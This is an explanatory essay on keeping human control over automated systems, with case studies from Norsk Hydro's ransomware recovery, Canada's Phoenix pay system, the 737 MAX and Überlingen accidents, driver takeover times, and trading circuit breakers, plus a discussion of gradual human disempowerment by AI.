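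Hydro says four of its five business areas produced close to their normal output by using laborious manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption. The company put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner.

In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, two executives describe how uneven the fallback was. Most factories could keep running at first because their machines were not directly connected to the company's IT platform. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, so staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed copies. A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, worked almost as usual because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and had printed out all the orders every Monday morning.

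Some of Hydro's machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, would not go as far as the newspapers that credited pensioners with saving the company, but he admitted that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" from its factories. Hydro concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

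Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack, though not for one of this size, and it kept separate backups to rebuild its systems from. But the ring binder in Belgium existed only because of one manager's habit, and the retired operators were available because the company had automated their machines recently enough that they were still alive and remembered the work. After another thirty years, a company will need a fallback other than its retired operators.

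### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government dismantled much of the payroll operation it could have fallen back on before it knew whether the replacement worked. In 2009 it began changing how it paid its 290,000 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*. It planned to replace a 40-year-old pay system and move the pay advisers of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The move began in 2012 and affected about 1,200 advisers' positions. The new system, Phoenix, was supposed to automate many steps that advisers had done by hand.

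Each adviser had previously handled about 184 employees' files, and the government expected Phoenix to raise this to at least 400. But in July 2015, seven months before the launch, the government knew that the staff in Miramichi could handle only about 150 each, according to Canadian Payroll Reporter. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, and their replacements were still learning.

The government launched Phoenix anyway. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* found that officials had not fully tested it and had no adequate contingency plan. The system underpaid some employees, overpaid others and left some unpaid. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the minister then responsible recalled hearing there was "no going back". Officials had explained that departments were already moving to different systems, and that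 the government had let advisers go or reassigned them.

The government eventually brought advisers back, and the Auditor General testified, in another record on openparliament.ca, that it ended up with more of them than before. They came back to deal with Phoenix's errors, but the old system did not come back. The Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million* notes that Phoenix was meant to save $70 million a year, so the repairs would use up more than seven years of planned savings. It also mentions that Statistics Canada had kept its old pay system for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census, so at least one agency could pay some of its staff without Phoenix.

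More than 233,000 transactions, affecting at least 133,000 employees, were still unresolved in September 2025, according to the Canadian Press's *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026). The government expects all departments to have moved from Phoenix to another automated system by March 2031, 15 years after Phoenix launched.

Losing the advisers did not cause all of this, because Phoenix lacked essential functions and would have made mistakes whoever was available to correct them. The Auditor General also acknowledged that he was speaking with hindsight when he said the advisers could have helped straight away. Still, the case follows Collingridge's sequence closely. The government could have kept its advisers cheaply, but it had no proof that it needed them until they were gone, and then it had to recruit and train replacements during a crisis.

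### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and most governments live on taxes from their citizens' work. If AI did most of that work, people would lose this hidden source of influence. They would also have less money to spend, and so less influence on the economy as consumers.

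The closest existing example is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can therefore give less attention to its citizens. Rentier states are evidence for the mechanism, but they do not show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy.

All four obstacles to taking back a task reappear at this larger scale. Companies and countries automate to keep up with their rivals, and AI works too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. The human fallback may start to disappear before the automation arrives, because people have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to replace. Dependence also makes repairs difficult. If a government supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the state while the state stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues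 conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not make people better off, as new technology usually has. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with other work, whereas AI may compete with human thinking in almost every task. People who notice the change may also be unable to stop it, they argue, because companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which people would need in order to resist.

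Jedlička finds this account too passive. He argues that it includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes and political movements. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government has tighter control over its economy, so he thinks a uniform and permanent loss of influence is unlikely.

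The differences between countries are the stronger objection. A country that automates slowly will still have people and institutions that others could learn from, although competition may push it to catch up. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so the history of resistance is better evidence that people fight automation than that they can reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. If they are right, past revolts are a poor guide, because past governments still needed human soldiers and police to put them down.

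### Delegations that last because they work

People leave many delegations in place simply because they are satisfied with them. Passengers have operated their own lifts for decades, and few building owners want to pay attendants again. Most large employers could not go back to working out wages with pen and paper, and few would want to. In the two-year example, the automation is sound four times out of five, and in those cases the best policy is to dismantle the fallback. An organisation that preserved every old skill would spend a lot on fallbacks it never used.

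This is a good reply to anyone who treats every permanent delegation as a loss of control. But while the automation works, an organization that is satisfied with it looks the same as one that is locked in, because both keep using it. The difference appears when someone wants to go back, as Canadian officials discovered with Phoenix. Norsk Hydro also had good reason to be satisfied with its automated machines until it needed people who could run them by hand.

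An automated system may also work well for some people and badly for others. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing while ordinary people lose their say in what it produces. The owners of such an economy might see no reason to reverse the automation, and people who wanted to reverse it might no longer have the power to do so.

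## Override and takeover: who has the last word

An organisation may have weeks or months to take back a task, but someone who steps in while a machine is running may have only seconds. The person and the machine may also be giving opposite commands, so designers have to decide beforehand which command takes effect.

### Six conditions for a usable override

A person can use an override only if they:

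1. can see that they need to intervene
2. understand what the machine is doing
3. have enough time
4. have the authority to overrule the machine
5. have a control that works in the state the system is in at that moment
6. can leave the system somewhere safe

A takeover usually needs all six conditions, while a simple stop needs fewer. Meeting most of the conditions for a takeover may not help. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, met most of them but misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

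The fifth condition is easy to overlook, because a control that works in one mode may not work in another. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. The co-pilot had accidentally selected a mode in which the autopilot abandons the landing and climbs. The pilots tried to push the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot used the trim on the tail to raise it. On that model at the time, pushing against the autopilot did not override it. The aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical, then stalled. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot, but they didn't know it was causing the problem.

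Sometimes a person cannot do the machine's job. Olson's example is an automatic landing in very poor visibility, which demands more precision than a human pilot can provide. A pilot who dislikes what the automation is doing has to give it new instructions instead of finishing the landing by hand.

### Hard and soft limits

An airliner's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, Airbus used computers to stop pilots from flying outside it. The aircraft is "fly-by-wire", meaning computers process the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces. Airbus has made flight envelope protection standard on every aircraft programme since, according to its *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023).

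These are hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest climb the computers allow. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, beginning with the 777, have soft limits. Airways Magazine's *Airbus flight laws* explains that near the edge of the envelope the controls become harder to move and the crew get visual and audible warnings, but the pilot can push past the limits in an emergency. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority".

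The difference between Airbus and Boeing is partly one of degree. Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) points out that all jet airliners warn or resist a pilot near the edge of the envelope. Airbus has somewhat more of these systems, and they act slightly earlier. Airbus's limits also disappear in a basic backup mode called direct law, but according to Flight Deck Friend the crew cannot select this mode. Airbus pilots therefore get full authority only when the computers have lost some of their ability to help.

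#### The argument for each

The case for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can demand everything the aircraft can safely give without having to judge the limit. Marginal Revolution describes this as being able to pull back as hard as you like without breaking the aircraft. With soft limits, the pilot has to find the limit by feel, perhaps while flying toward mountains.

The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is sometimes better than losing it. Airbus's hard limit on the load on an aircraft is 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the normal force of gravity. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, conceded that more than 3.8 g might damage the structure. But Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics bubble of protection* (1999) quotes him as adding that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised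 by terrain impact".

Rogers's argument is weaker at low speed than it looks. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed can pull at most 1.3², or about 1.7 g, before it stalls. To reach 2.5 g, it has to fly at about 1.6 times its stalling speed. On a slow approach among mountains, the wing would stall before the pilot reached Airbus's limit on g, so being allowed to exceed that limit would not help. The extra authority matters at higher speeds, especially when pulling out of a dive.

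#### What the accidents show

Supporters of soft limits cite the 1985 dive of a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose autopilot had masked a failing engine. The crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover, and a hard limit might have prevented that recovery. However, Airbus's system also limits how far an aircraft can bank, so it might have kept the 747 from rolling into the dive.

Olson cites the A320 that crashed in France in 1988, during a low, slow pass at a demonstration flight, as an example against hard limits. He attributes the crash to the pilot's inability to understand and override limits whose designers had not foreseen such a manoeuvre. French investigators put more weight on the crew's decision to fly so low and so slowly, and on their delay in adding power. The limit that stopped the pilot from raising the nose further may also have prevented a stall.

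Neither accident shows which design is better, because nobody can rerun it with the other manufacturer's computers. Comparing the accident rates of Airbus and Boeing fleets would not settle the question either. The aircraft differ in age, routes and crew training, and very few flights come near the limits. On present evidence, the choice depends on whether a designer worries more about a pilot overstressing a sound aircraft or a computer blocking the only manoeuvre that would have worked.

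A hard limit also depends on the computer having accurate readings of the aircraft's speed and angle. If a sensor is wrong, the computer may enforce a limit that the aircraft is nowhere near.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing has traditionally given pilots final authority over automation, but this did not prevent two 737 MAX 8 crashes in which pilots struggled against automation acting on false data. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

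The MAX had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that Boeing added it to make the new aircraft handle like the previous 737. When the nose rose too far, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose back down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it worked only with the flaps up.

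#### How the Lion Air crew lost control

The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was faulty. At liftoff, the stall warning began to shake the captain's control column, and it continued throughout the flight. Alerts soon indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. The 737 has separate computers for each side, and the crew have to work out which side is right. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.

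The crew then raised the flaps, as they would after any take-off, without knowing that this armed MCAS, which pushed the nose down. The captain lowered the flaps a little, which stopped it, but they were soon up again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why. From then on, each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with a thumb switch on his control column. He countered 21 activations this way without mentioning it to the first officer. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not correct the trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the water.

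In other 737s, pulling back on the control column against the trim motor triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor. Boeing had disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back. The same pull that stopped a runaway autopilot therefore had no effect on MCAS. Barshi and colleagues call the aircraft's behaviour apparently non-deterministic, because its designers could predict it but a pilot who could not tell which system was moving the tail could not. This is a severe kind of mode confusion, since the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, existed.

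#### How the cut-out switches failed

Pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric trim motor. They could then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel connected to it by cables. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, used these switches and reached Jakarta safely.

The Ethiopian crew, who had supposedly learned about MCAS after the first crash, also switched off the electric trim. By then MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of speed, so flying 40 per cent faster roughly doubles it. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand but could not move it. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on, which also restored MCAS, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final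 time.

| Condition | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the need | The captain kept correcting the trim, but the first officer may not have noticed | The crew recognised a trim problem |
| Understanding | Nobody on board knew about MCAS | The crew probably knew about MCAS, amid several misleading alerts |
| Time | About 12 minutes in all, but very little after the handover | About 6 minutes, with speed building up |
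| Authority | Full | Full |
| A working control | The thumb switch and cut-out switches worked, but pulling back did not stop MCAS | The cut-out switches worked, but the hand wheel would not turn |
| Somewhere safe | Flight with the flaps down, which kept MCAS off | None until the crew could correct the trim |

Authority was the only condition that both crews fully met, and it was not enough to save them. The earlier Lion Air crew's success shows that the override could work. It also helps explain why a designer might overestimate the override, because the hand wheel worked at moderate speeds but worked poorly at the speeds a diving aircraft reaches.

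The pilots' performance also mattered. The Lion Air captain never told his colleague what he was doing with the trim, and the Ethiopian crew did not reduce power. But Barshi and colleagues argue that a continuous stall warning just after take-off would frighten any crew and reduce their ability to reason. An override that works only when pilots are calm is therefore unreliable in an emergency.

#### The redesign

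The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared a modified MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once, instead of repeatedly, each time the nose rises too far. It can now move the stabiliser only as far as a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The regulator also required pilots to train for MCAS in a simulator.

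The limit on MCAS's strength is the most important change for human control, because it makes the pilot's instinctive reaction effective even if the pilot doesn't know what is wrong. When the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is wrong, but it can shut MCAS off, because the aircraft can fly without it. The hand wheel is still harder to turn at high speed, but crews should now seldom need it to recover from an MCAS failure.

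Barshi and colleagues think designers could have found the hidden conflict earlier by writing down how the machine works and comparing that with what pilots believe, much as Rushby did for the autopilot that failed to level off. They worked this out after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it is uncertain whether Boeing's engineers would have seen the conflict beforehand.

### The collision over Überlingen

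The MAX accidents suggest that a person should be able to overrule a machine, but a collision over southern Germany led aviation authorities to the opposite rule. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner collided near Überlingen. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

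Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two TCAS-equipped aircraft come too close, their systems exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots still fly the aircraft and can ignore the instruction.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. The crew started down, and seconds later their TCAS commanded a climb. The aviation journalist David Learmount reports that they continued to descend, and that the controller's repeated instruction may have confirmed their decision. The 757's TCAS had commanded a descent, which its crew began at once, so both aircraft were now descending.

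The Tupolev crew noticed the warning. In the BFU's second-by-second record of cockpit remarks, one crew member points out the system's instruction to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. Learmount found that Russian operating procedures gave priority to the controller, while European airlines told pilots to follow the system, so the crew were not simply being reckless.

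The controller did not know he was contradicting TCAS. According to the investigators' account in Code7700's *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the 757's crew reported their descent at 21:35:19, and the aircraft collided 13 seconds later.

#### Why one rule was safer than two

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would probably have worked if both crews had followed him. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so if the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS would also have worked if both crews had followed it.

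The Tupolev crew could see the conflict, had working controls and believed they had the authority to ignore TCAS. But they could not know that their choice had undone a plan coordinated between the two aircraft's TCAS units. The six conditions establish whether someone can override a machine, but not whether doing so is wise when other people are relying on the machine's decision.

The BFU concluded that pilots needed a single procedure, to follow the TCAS instruction immediately and then tell the controller. An extract in PPRuNe's *Investigation Report May 2004* explains that checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allowed exceptions only for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew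 of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, had by then changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule takes authority from the controller and most of the discretion from the pilot, but the pilot still flies the aircraft.

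The case for this rule depends on features that many automated systems lack. TCAS has one narrow task, its instructions are useful for less than a minute, and it has information about the other aircraft that neither crew can gather as quickly. The automated instruction was also most valuable when the human system around it had already become unreliable. The investigators blamed failings in air traffic control as well as the pilots. Only one controller was working, at two separate workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment.

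### A machine that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves pilots in control most of the time but takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and hands back control.

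One of its rescues involved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw this and repeatedly radioed him to recover. The instructor had the awareness and understanding that an override needs but no access to the controls, where the student sat unconscious. The system pulled the aircraft up with less than four seconds left.

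#### Three requirements in order

Engineers ranked three requirements for Auto GCAS. The first is to do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second is to avoid interfering with the pilot, and the third is to prevent collisions.

This order suits fighter pilots, who deliberately fly low and dive at targets. If the system stepped in whenever the ground looked close, it would be a nuisance, and pilots might switch it off. It waits until the last moment, which leaves the pilot free to do anything from which the aircraft can still recover. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that pilots can override the system even then. The system resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts unless the person vetoes it. Because it acts by default, it protects pilots who are in no condition to use the veto.

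Auto GCAS and the original MCAS both moved an aircraft without the pilot's command. Auto GCAS is meant to act once, when the pilot has failed to respond, and then return control. MCAS acted repeatedly against pilots who were responding. The comparison suggests that a designer can reasonably let a machine take control from a pilot who is doing nothing, but needs much better evidence before letting it oppose one who is actively flying.

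#### The record

In tests that ended in 2010, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real flying, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence, but real emergencies may differ from planned tests.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts may differ only because the organisations last updated their pages at different times. When Lockheed Martin's Israeli chief executive announced a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with the system, she said it had saved "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

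Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Here the judgement is fairly safe, because the system acts so late that a pilot who had not yet responded would have had almost no time to do so. The published totals leave out how often the system pulled up when it didn't need to and how many aircraft crashed despite it. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to two of its own types of jet.

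### How long drivers take to take over

Auto GCAS takes control when a pilot has failed to act, but a partly automated car often hands control to its driver when the system reaches its limits. Designers then need to know how much warning to give the driver.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average takeover times for 520 experimental conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

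Some of that range comes from what drivers were doing and how the car warned them.

| Comparison within the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting an audible warning instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

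The figure for audible warnings rests on only a few studies. Practice helps people take over, and many experiments had each participant do so several times, which is a reason to distrust the overall mean. A real driver may go months without a request and then get one unexpectedly.

#### Why the mean is not a safe warning time

A warning as long as the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers. Suppose individual drivers' times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Then:

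| Warning time | Share of drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | About 40 per cent |
| 5.5 seconds | About 5 per cent |
| 7.7 seconds | About 1 per cent |
| 10 seconds | About 0.2 per cent |

Even the last row would mean about 2,000 late responses in every million requests. The calculation is also probably too optimistic, because the 1.45 seconds describes how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, and individual drivers also differ within each condition. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). In one study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

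The averages exclude drivers who never responded, although they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues write that collision risk depends on such extreme cases, for example a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much warning would be safe.

It is also hard to choose a warning time from such data because drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, average takeover times rose from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second warning to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. Lengthening the warning would therefore change the behaviour that had been measured. Much of the extra time may be useful, because drivers use it to check their mirrors and sit properly.

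#### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A driver who has just touched the brake or steering wheel may not yet have the car under control. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady steering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of these problems, but drivers also react fastest in the most dangerous situations, where a crash is more likely anyway.

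The two reviews conflict on how urgency and traffic affect response times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had to consider other traffic. The review of 51 studies associates urgent requests with slower responses and heavy traffic with faster ones. The reviews defined and grouped the conditions differently, which may explain the conflict, but the conflict is still a reason not to set a warning time based on either one.

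*Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* adds that takeover time is affected by silent failures, in which the automation stops working without warning and the driver has to notice the problem from the road or the car's movement. It also reports that fatigue and alcohol affect how well people drive after taking over.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time to take over, using longer-range sensors or warnings sent between cars. They also recommend banning handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. These measures would help a driver who is awake and able to respond. If the driver is asleep or unconscious, a longer warning only delays the crash unless the car can stop safely by itself.

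## Designs that pause a system or reverse its actions

A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need its driver to react faster. Designers of other automated systems can likewise lengthen the recovery window by pausing the system or limiting how much it can affect. They can also shorten the repair by saving an earlier state, so that people can restore it first and look for the cause later.

### Emergency stops

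A worker who sees a sleeve caught in a roller presses the red emergency stop button without first working out what went wrong. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It cuts power to its moving parts at once, and they coast to rest | A small conveyor belt |
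| 1 | It brakes under power, then cuts the power | A heavy saw blade that would otherwise keep spinning |
| 2 | It brakes under power and leaves the power on | A robot arm that holds its position between jobs |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to give a separate command to start it. Category 0 is simpler and has fewer parts that can fail, while category 1 may bring a heavy blade to rest sooner. Engineers choose the category in advance, so the worker only has to press the button.

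### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes, then began selling aggressively. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

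At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's "stop logic" paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Stop logic is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level and so push the price down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (IFM, 2011).

Buying then picked up and prices stabilised. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The recovery therefore began without anyone switching off the program that had helped cause the fall. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds either. Regulators released their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of reports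 from the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with leading to the rally, but CME owns the exchange that designed the pause. Slides from the SEC (2010), which regulates the share markets, also date the rebound to the pause. The timing fits, and a pause that lets buyers place orders could plausibly end a shortage of buyers. But the stop logic triggers only when prices are under extreme pressure, so some rebound might have followed anyway.

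The pause also covered only one market. A second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. CME Group called for uniform rules on such cancellations, since traders need to know beforehand which trades will stand.

### Circuit breakers and kill functions

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a covered stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of its band.

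A separate circuit breaker covers the whole US stock market. Its current thresholds date from 2013 and are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day |

The first threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

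A single firm's software can do great damage without moving the index by 7 per cent, so regulators also require controls inside trading firms. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The American market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. It does not specifically require a kill switch, although American exchanges offer them.

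An automatic block stops an order before it reaches the market, without anyone having to decide at the time. A kill function usually needs someone to notice a problem and decide to use it, and it cancels only unfilled orders. At Knight Capital, a kill function could have stopped the losses from growing but could not have reversed the purchases the firm had already made.

### How a pause can do harm

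A trading halt may speed up the fall it is meant to slow, because traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell first. Researchers call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell by 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour of the market opening, and reached 7 per cent only a few minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that day, less than a week after introducing it.

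The two thresholds were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The American thresholds are farther apart. But investors in China were already worried about the economy and the currency, so some of the selling would have happened even without a circuit breaker.

A halt can also be too short. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might not be long enough after a major news event. Traders can correct a temporary imbalance in seconds, but they may need much longer to understand a bank failure.

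Stopping is dangerous when a system has no safe state. A crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load if an emergency stop cuts power to the magnet, so the magnet needs a separate or backup supply. A halt in futures trading can leave an investor who holds shares unable to limit the risk by selling futures as planned. Software can also be unsafe to stop halfway through a task. If an AI agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy but not yet bought the new one, stopping it leaves the customer uninsured.

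### Limiting how much can go wrong

Designers can also limit the damage a mistake does before anyone notices it. In a staged release, a company sends new software to a small share of its users, watches for problems and then sends it to more.

CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 affected about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company replaced it 78 minutes later. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, the update would have crashed about 85,000, even if the company had responded no faster. At ten minutes per computer, manual repairs would have taken about 14,000 hours instead of 1.4 million. The smaller release would also have given CrowdStrike about 100 times as long to respond before any given number of computers crashed.

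This limit holds only if the fault shows up during the trial. A mistake in how software handles the last day of the month could pass a two-hour test on the 12th and then affect everyone. With security software, waiting also leaves the other 99 per cent of computers without the new protection.

Delayed deletion gives people time to change their minds. The software hides a file or database and erases it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway has allowed since the PocketOS incident. IT Brew describes a similar delay for new records at a cleaning company, where an agent that processed job reports might overwrite a correct record. CJ Combs, a consultant, added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who must check them to catch and undo a mistake.

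Keeping old data so that actions can be reversed conflicts with the wishes of people who want it erased. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact a user asks an AI agent to delete can survive in a summary the agent made earlier. Each copy kept to make an action reversible is another that someone has to find when a person has a good reason to want the data erased.

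Spending limits are simpler. A company can give a purchasing agent a card that declines payments beyond $500 a day, which caps the agent's spending however fast it places orders. But 20 agents with such cards could together spend $10,000 a day. The limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as an agent emailing a confidential file.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases have reversed unfinished work for decades. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, a bank's database subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the computer fails in between, the database uses its log to cancel the subtraction. Once both changes are complete, the database "commits" them, which makes them permanent. Until then, it normally keeps other users from seeing or changing the affected data.

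That works well when a task takes a fraction of a second in a single database. A holiday booking may take several minutes and involve three companies, and an airline will not freeze its seats while a customer chooses a hotel.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into smaller transactions. Each transaction commits separately and has a compensating action that people or software can use if a later step fails.

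| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Cancel the flight |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Cancel the hotel |
| 3 | Hire a car | None needed if this step fails |

If no cars are available, the booking software works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The customer isn't left with a half-booked holiday, but may have lost a $50 cancellation fee. Before the cancellation, the airline may have told another traveller that the flight was full. A saga guarantees less than a transaction because other people can see and act on the intermediate steps.

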